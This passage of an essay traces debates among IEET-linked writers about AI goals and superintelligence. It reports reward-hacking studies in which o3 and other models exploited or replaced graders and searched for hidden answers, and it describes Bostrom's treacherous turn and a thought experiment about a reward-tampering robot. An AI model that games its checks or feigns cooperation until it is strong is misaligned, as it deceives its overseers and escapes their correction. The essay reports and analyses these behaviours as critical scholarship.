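Comparing how two machines would handle the dopamine drip makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that the programmers of the first machine defined happiness as a certain level of dopamine and made raising that level its fixed goal. The machine believes the protests. It concludes that people hate the drip, that the programmers made an error, and that they will probably try to switch it off. None of this changes how much dopamine the drip delivers, so the machine goes ahead. It may even doubt its calculation of the dose and check it first. It can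 do all this without a false belief, a contradiction or a doctrine of infallibility.

Suppose the other machine's goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by making people happy, and it treats the dopamine definition as a first guess. The protests are then evidence that the guess was wrong, so the machine should stop and ask. If it went ahead, it would be making the blunder Loosemore described, and we would expect it to blunder elsewhere too.

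Loosemore is right about the machine that treats its goal as open to correction, and Bensinger is right about the machine with a fixed goal. They disagree about which of the two people are likely to build, and how hard it is to build the correctable one on purpose. A reader of Loosemore's longer text asked him why a machine programmed to maximise one thing, "B001", would switch to "B002" on learning that its programmers would have preferred it. Loosemore replied that the reader was reciting the standard line his paper had already demolished, which hardly answers the question.

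His more considered reply was that Bensinger had refuted a claim he never made, that a machine able to understand the words "be friendly" must be friendly. He was objecting to the story as told, in which the machine sincerely wants to make people happy and sincerely concludes that the drip will do it. A story in which the machine wanted something else all along would be a different one. He added that in his design, checking with human beings would be part of the goal, so the machine would want to check as much as it wanted anything else.

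Loosemore was right about the wording. The MIRI passage he quoted describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", and a benevolent machine would hardly store people in jars. One of his sharpest critics on LessWrong also disliked the word "benevolence" there. But correcting the wording does not remove the danger, because a machine that its makers wrongly believe to be benevolent could still do everything in the story. In his rejoinder, Loosemore describes a safe machine but does not explain how anyone would make sure they had built one.

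### What real models do

In 2012 nobody could test any of this, because no machine understood requests well enough. An AI that learned to collect points instead of racing in the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not understand that people wanted it to race. By 2025 researchers could ask a model what people wanted it to do.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 often engaged in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had given o3 tasks in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that searched the running scoring system for the correct answer, returned that answer as its own, and disabled the step that made accurate timing possible. METR then asked o3 ten times whether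 this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its tricks were what the user wanted. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that this scenario was somewhat contrived, and that a model might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

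These results are awkward for Loosemore. He had asked why a machine would pass every other test of understanding and fail this one. On the graphics task, o3 passed this one too, but then did what it knew the user did not want. It is also a neural network, with its knowledge spread over an enormous number of connections, so it has far more in common with his swarm than with the logical machine he blamed. His better argument predicts that such a flaw would hold back a machine's development, but it did not hold back o3's. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat because cheating had earned rewards in training.

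Later work supports METR on that point. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models before and after *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. In one of the paper's eight tests, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Newer models still game tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in a sealed environment with the answers removed, and nearly all of the models searched for the answers anyway. They rarely did so on easy problems.

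This supports Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring, but not his picture of a machine with one fixed goal. A machine that cared only about its score should cheat on easy problems too, unless honest work is the easier way to score. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that looks more like pressure. It rises as a model's failures mount up, and it kept rising in the turns before the model cheated on difficult or impossible coding tasks. Moderately reducing this activity in one model, Qwen, made it cheat less, but reducing it much further made the model begin to read failed tests as passes. In another model, the pattern did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that ended in honest failure, so it can't be the whole explanation.

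Bensinger assumed that programmers must fix the goal before the machine can understand it, which has also turned out to be wrong for the models we have. A language model learns from text what people mean by happiness or consent, and its developers then train its conduct, partly with written principles that rely on this understanding. This is much closer to what Loosemore hoped for, and it works to some extent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found large differences between companies' models, with Grok 4 gaming the most and two Claude models the least. Forbidding the specific trick nearly ended the cheating in a test about sales quotas, but did much less in the coding tests.

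It is still unclear whether any of these models has something stable enough to call a goal. Because the field has no theory of when and why reward hacking happens, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) takes hypotheses from criminology. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), some behaviour that looks safe comes from a model misunderstanding its situation, and such a model might behave worse if it understood more.

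### The robot that could edit its own reward

In *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*, an essay about the intelligence explosion, Eubanks (2012) imagines an asteroid mine where robots do all the work, repair themselves and design their own upgrades. One of them, 0x2A, has an internal reward, "something analogous to joy in humans", which its software calculates from the ore it has mined, the energy it has spent, the damage it has suffered and other factors. The robot keeps improving its hardware and programs to earn more reward.

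As the mining robot 0x2A learns more about its own design, it finds loopholes that give it the joy of accomplishment for less ore. After another large gain in ability, it learns to write numbers directly into the inputs of its reward calculation, which then registers mining that never took place. Actual mining is now wasted effort and most of the robot's parts are unnecessary, so it removes them one by one until nothing that works is left.

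Eubanks thought this would happen to any mind that understood itself well enough. A motive acts through a signal, and a mind that can alter itself will find it simpler to tamper with the signal than to do what the signal is meant to prompt. Each upgrade therefore carries some risk of a fatal decline, and there is a highest level of intelligence that a mind can sustain. He called this limit the "Frontier of Occam", after Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. People already tamper with their own signals in primitive ways, with sweeteners, contraception and cocaine. He imagined a program with sliders for the emotions, which would let someone who wanted to lose weight change how they felt about their appearance instead.

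He also offered this as a reason why we see no aliens. If civilisations had been spreading for six billion years and had now reached every star in the galaxy except ours, their number would, on his figures, have doubled only about once every 157 million years. Yet a journey between stars should take no more than tens of thousands of years. He inferred that most civilisations collapse before they can spread. But he assumed that the civilisations exist, and an empty galaxy would explain the silence just as well. Eubanks admitted that his evidence was thin and that the argument might be "no more than another science fiction plot device".

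The standard reply, from Yudkowsky, is that a machine will protect the goal it already has. If 0x2A's goal is to get ore, false readings don't help it, so it will not tamper with its reward. Steve Omohundro had argued this in "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and Eubanks added a reference to that paper at a reader's suggestion, two days after his essay appeared. By the same reasoning, the machine with the fixed goal would stick to its drip.

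Eubanks had partly foreseen the reply. He allowed that a mind with an overriding caution against changing itself might be protected, but thought this caution would also rule out rapid improvement. That doesn't follow, since a robot could refuse to change its goals and still give itself faster processors. But it would have to check that each upgrade left its goals intact, and if motives can drift, as Hughes feared, the checking might slow it down considerably.

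The reply fails if 0x2A wants the joy rather than the ore, because false readings then give it what it wants. But in that case the end of the story is doubtful, because only a robot with no interest in its own future would prune itself away to nothing. A robot that wants its joy to last has reasons to become more capable, since it needs power, spare parts and protection from owners who have noticed that the ore has stopped coming.

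The behavior of real models supports the first half of the story. In another of METR's examples, o3 replaced the program that graded its answers with one that always reported success, which is close to what 0x2A does with its readings. o3 did not then dismantle itself, but it had no opportunity to, because it could not redesign itself and METR's scores gave it no reward.

For a similar reason, AI's growing share of AI research in 2026 does not test Eubanks's claim. The models help to design and train their successors, but people still choose what the training rewards and which results to keep. If a new model ended up like 0x2A, its developers would discard it, repair the reward and start again. This resembles an exception Eubanks made for a population of machines whose members reproduce before they decline. A test would need a system with lasting control over its own reward and nobody able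 to restore it.

Reward hacking may affect this research less dramatically. METR points out that work on making AI more capable has fairly robust measures of success, such as how fast a program runs, while work on making it safe has weaker ones. Models that game their measures could therefore hold back the automation of safety research while leaving the automation of capabilities research largely unharmed.

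## How did IEET writers answer Bostrom's Superintelligence?

Loosemore and Eubanks were arguing against a story scattered across magazine columns, web pages and conference talks. Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the case for alarm in one book, which critics could answer step by step. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), written for the IEET's journal, was the longest answer. Goertzel accepted most of Bostrom's premises but thought the book made a possible disaster sound probable. Among other writers around the institute, some defended the alarm, some expected engineers to solve the problem in time, and some asked why this danger frightens people more than less dramatic ones.

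### The argument of the book

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that our fate would depend on a superintelligent machine much as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. He thought such a machine was somewhat likely to be built this century but did not claim that a breakthrough was near. Most of the book is about what would happen after one was built.

The argument relies on the point Bensinger made against Loosemore, that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*. For example, a machine as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal.

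Bostrom also argues that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, which he calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The grass-counting AI will count more grass if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has better technology and more resources. People could therefore be an obstacle to it even if it doesn't hate them.

Whether anyone could stop it depends on how quickly it gains ability. Bostrom expressed this as a ratio:

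rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to improve. At first the effort comes from the developers. After a "crossover" point it comes mostly from the machine, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If the effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, its intelligence grows at a steady rate. In the fastest case the takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and one project could get far enough ahead to become a singleton.

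Bostrom concluded that we would probably get only one chance to solve the *control problem*, which is how to control what a superintelligence does. Watching how the machine behaves while it is weak might not help, because a machine with bad goals has every reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to win, a danger he called the *treacherous turn*.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015), then at Arizona State University, judged that the book had demolished the view that we can ignore the subject for now, but he did not think it had settled how fast machine intelligence would grow. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who regards intelligence as a large collection of useful mental tools with no single place to improve it, and so doubts that one project could outrun the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity would stall machines'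 progress, which in Bostrom's formula means that recalcitrance rises sharply. If either is right, a machine with a bad goal would still be dangerous, but people would have time to notice and respond.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel thought people could build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and he led OpenCog, an open-source project to do so. In 2010 he had published a blog essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", because people at that institute predicted catastrophe so often and so vehemently. He granted that most possible minds would be indifferent to us, but he doubted that anyone could know what indifferent machines would do, since they might go elsewhere and leave us alone. His main objection was that a machine we build would not resemble a mind picked at random, because people would design it, teach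 it and deal with it every day.

Goertzel raised the same objection to Bostrom's book five years later. He agreed that physics allows superintelligence, that self-improving software is a likely route to it, and that nobody could predict its course. He expected human-level AI within one or two decades, sooner than most experts in the surveys Bostrom cited, and superintelligence fairly soon after that. But he rejected Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would quite likely kill everyone.

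However, he misstates what Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe. He says they think a machine with friendly goals would probably drift away from those goals as it rewrote itself, and he agrees. In fact, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think a machine would protect the goals it has, while Goertzel expected drift.

He objected to the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. The laws of physics, he argued, also permit your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals very clever machines are likely to have. This is a good question, and the thesis does not answer it. But Bostrom needs the thesis only to refute the reassuring idea that intelligence brings good goals with it. Bostrom gives his reasons for expecting bad goals later, in examples much like the dopamine drip, such as a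 machine that is told to make us smile and paralyses our faces into a grin.

Goertzel replied that these examples count against machines that maximise a simple, explicit goal. A machine that absorbed human values by living among people might never make such a mistake, though he admitted that it could learn the wrong lessons or turn treacherous. He also thought a superintelligent mind was very unlikely to organise itself around a goal as stupid as turning the universe into paperclips. Loosemore's argument is similar, and Bensinger's reply to him, that a goal can look stupid to us without causing the machine any trouble, applies here too.

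Goertzel was better on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would seek things like resources and survival. He asked whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and compared the thesis to a dog's prediction that future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields. He also argued that self-preservation might die out among the most powerful systems. If one machine is free to create any successor, while its rival may create only successors that share its identity and goals, the freer machine has more designs to choose from and should win a contest between them. Goertzel did not think such a contest very likely. His argument does count against the idea that machines will keep their goals for ever, but it should not reassure people. The contest would favour whichever successor is best at gaining power, and Goertzel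 gives no reason why that successor would need fewer resources.

Much of Goertzel's complaint is about tone. Bostrom called one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and wrote no corresponding chapter about utopia. He described a fast takeoff as a game that is "already lost" before anyone notices, without considering that the new machine might be friendly. Goertzel conceded that no sentence in the book calls extinction probable, but he thought the choice of topics implied it. The criticism is partly fair, but Bostrom warned in his preface that many of his points were "probably wrong", and Brundage thought the book described the benefits of a well-designed superintelligence eloquently.

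### Intelligence without a fixed goal

Goertzel believed that Yudkowsky had already stated every big idea in the book. In his account, Yudkowsky put the ideas bluntly, for young enthusiasts, while Bostrom argued them carefully enough that sober adults had to listen. He thought they also shared a blind spot, because both pictured a mind as something that maximises a reward. He saw a small sign of this in Yudkowsky's remark that he could not recall what his liver does, which Goertzel considered typical of a thinker with little interest in self-organising systems.

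Goertzel preferred the theory of *open-ended intelligence* developed by David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They define intelligence as a process in which many different agents interact, become increasingly coordinated and form new, larger individuals. No preset goal directs the process. Their examples include evolution, the growth of a brain, beehives, slime moulds and human societies. On this view, a mind revises its goals as it develops, as a child does when it becomes interested in entirely new things. Weaver told Goertzel that competence and goals shape each other and "cannot seriously be decoupled", which, if true, makes the orthogonality thesis false.

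The theory describes people better than the grass-counter does, but it is less clear that it describes the machines people will build. Goertzel admitted that his own OpenCog was far more goal-driven than any human. The theory also gives no reason to expect a safer future, because a mind that may suddenly give up a long-held goal may also stop being kind to us. Goertzel called evolution, his main example of an open-ended process, extremely cruel and wasteful by human standards. He offered no guarantees and said that humanity had never had any.

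### Did Bostrom want a secret project?

Goertzel wrote that Bostrom was advocating for the United Nations and the world's governments to take control of AGI research and shelter a small elite group, perhaps a single person. He based this on two passages. In one, Bostrom says that an international project to build safe superintelligence would need extremely tight control, and that its scientists might have to live in isolation. In the other, Bostrom says that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project that employed one scientist.

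Neither passage recommends doing this. In the remarks on isolation, Bostrom describes the security such a project would need and adds that it may be nearly unattainable at present. In the remark about the single scientist, he explains that by broad collaboration he means that many people have a say in a project's aims, however few do the work. Goertzel quotes that explanation and reads it as elitism, but it is about democratic control.

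Bostrom's actual recommendations were much vaguer. Brundage identified two principles: that society should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it; and that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in service of widely shared ideals. He complained that the book says little about which technologies to slow, or how. Goertzel could therefore reasonably call Bostrom cautious, but could not reasonably call him an advocate of a UN monopoly. Goertzel partly conceded this near the end of his review, writing that Bostrom ventured the radical proposals "tentatively" and that the rest was mostly advice to proceed thoughtfully.

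Goertzel's fear of a secretive elite fits the early Singularity Institute better, since its informal plan, as he remembered it, was to work in secret. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called restricting AGI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny". Hughes had made a similar complaint, but he wanted governments to take charge, and Goertzel doubted that they could. He pointed out that regulating nuclear weapons already strained the world's political system, and that AGI needs no rare materials and has obvious commercial uses.

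Goertzel wanted to develop AGI quickly, thoughtfully and in the open. He followed Max More's *proactionary principle*, under which regulators should weigh the harm their restrictions do, including the benefits people lose, as well as the harm they prevent. He joked that we would never have taken up farming if an ancestor had insisted on certainty that it could not kill everybody. He argued that open-source code would let the whole world contribute technical and moral insight, and would probably lead to several AGIs that had to cooperate. He acknowledged that a dictator or a terrorist group could copy the code, but thought they would probably move more slowly than everyone else.

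He also revived his 2012 proposal for an "AGI Nanny", a moderately advanced system that would protect humanity from its own dangerous technologies while more powerful machines emerged gradually. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He rejected a general halt to technology because it would take a global police state, then admitted that the Nanny would be "a kind of" police state as well. He said it would be a compassionate one, but someone would first have to solve the control problem to make it compassionate and keep it so.

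### Defenders and optimists

Some writers connected with the IEET gave Bostrom more credit. John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, began a series of posts on his own blog with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), which treats the orthogonality thesis as central to the case for existential risk. He found a difficulty in the treacherous turn, Bostrom's argument that a machine's good behaviour cannot count as evidence that it is safe. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this argument with the sceptical theists' defence of belief in God, which says that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God because he may have reasons beyond our understanding. Danaher thought such reasoning undermines so much of what we ordinarily infer from experience that it could reduce the alarm to absurdity, but that it could instead give us a further reason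 to be alarmed.

Émile Torres, later a fierce critic of transhumanists and longtermists, was at the time alarmed about superintelligence. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, had written that AI is not an existential threat. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2017) replied that Shermer's case was "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" with little bearing on the problems that safety researchers study.

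In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, published in the IEET's journal, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) read Bostrom as urging us to delay human-level AI until we have solved the control problem, and argued that no delay was necessary. In his view, Bostrom's thought experiments show that we probably could not stop a superintelligence that set out to exterminate us, but not that progress in AI is likely to produce one.

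Agar then distinguished unsolved problems that we can expect to solve from those that we can't. In January 2016 nobody could build a battery to drive a car 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the answer would come from, whereas nobody has any idea how to bring a live Tyrannosaurus back from the Cretaceous. Agar thought the control problem was like the battery problem, one that we can expect to solve. Computers had proved good at chess and bad at finding the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so he expected them to acquire *agency*, the ability to form plans and act on them, only gradually. IBM's Watson had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not plan a trip to Christchurch. He thought that machines that acquired agency this gradually would probably be friendly.

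Gradual progress would certainly help, because people could study weak agents before they had to live with strong ones. But the comparison with batteries assumes that designers can learn from a failure and try again, which Bostrom denies in the case of superintelligence. He argues that an AI, unlike a battery, might behave well in the laboratory in order to get out.

### Skynet and the mole-rat

Nine years later Agar returned to the subject with Murilo Vilaça of the Fundação Oswaldo Cruz in Brazil. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) conceded that superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent. They asked how much we should worry about it, given everything else there is to worry about.

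The sociologist Max Weber used *charisma* for the quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman. Agar and Vilaça extend the idea to threats. Conservationists already see a similar effect with endangered species, since the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, is a highly charismatic threat, while climate change has little charisma, at least for people in rich countries, who notice it mostly as bad weather.

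Agar and Vilaça borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which each new fear leaves less worry for the others. They call a cause of greater worry *intrinsic* if it brings new evidence about the threat, and *extrinsic* if it doesn't. A paper showing that a warmer climate had helped a parasitic fungus to infect mice would be an intrinsic reason to fear the fungus. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which such a fungus destroys civilisation, is an extrinsic one. They accept that ChatGPT was evidence that justified a little more worry about superintelligence, but they suspect that much of the rest of the increase came from Hollywood.

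Their remedy is *imagination insurance*. Before an insurer prices a holiday policy, it lists the ways holidays go wrong, most of them mundane, such as lost luggage. Humanity should likewise list the ways it could go extinct, which requires only the effort of thinking. Scholars in the humanities could help find the mundane threats, and so could people whose imaginations are less influenced by Hollywood. When Agar visited Tonga in 2019, he heard people there discuss their future in a way that was entirely unfamiliar to him. Humanity should decide which threats deserve preparation only after making the list as long as possible.

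Listing the possibilities is sensible, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks was an early attempt. But a list cannot show that people worry too much about superintelligence. That would require an analysis of how likely it is and how soon it might come, which Agar and Vilaça acknowledge they do not offer. They compare superintelligence to an alien battle fleet due in 2030, which also breaks no law of physics. However, large companies are trying to build very intelligent machines, and nobody has seen any sign of the fleet.

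### Do stories of extinction distract people?

The finite pool is also a testable psychological claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related claim, that talk of doom makes people care less about the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

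On a five-point scale, the doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read about doom rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint that the headlines distracted them from those harms. But the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

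On LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took this as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, even for AI's present harms. Participants read a few headlines once and could give every danger a high score. A finite pool would matter most when people have to choose what to spend money or time on. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other social issues, but their article reports no result on worry about climate change, which is Agar and Vilaça's main example.

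Other surveys suggest that extinction by AI often moves people less than other concerns do. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, studied the 26 per cent of Americans who rejected a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, mentioned by 36 per cent of them, was that other things matter more, often climate change. Those who cited climate change did treat the two worries as rivals, but they put climate change first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and dangers to jobs and children moved people most.
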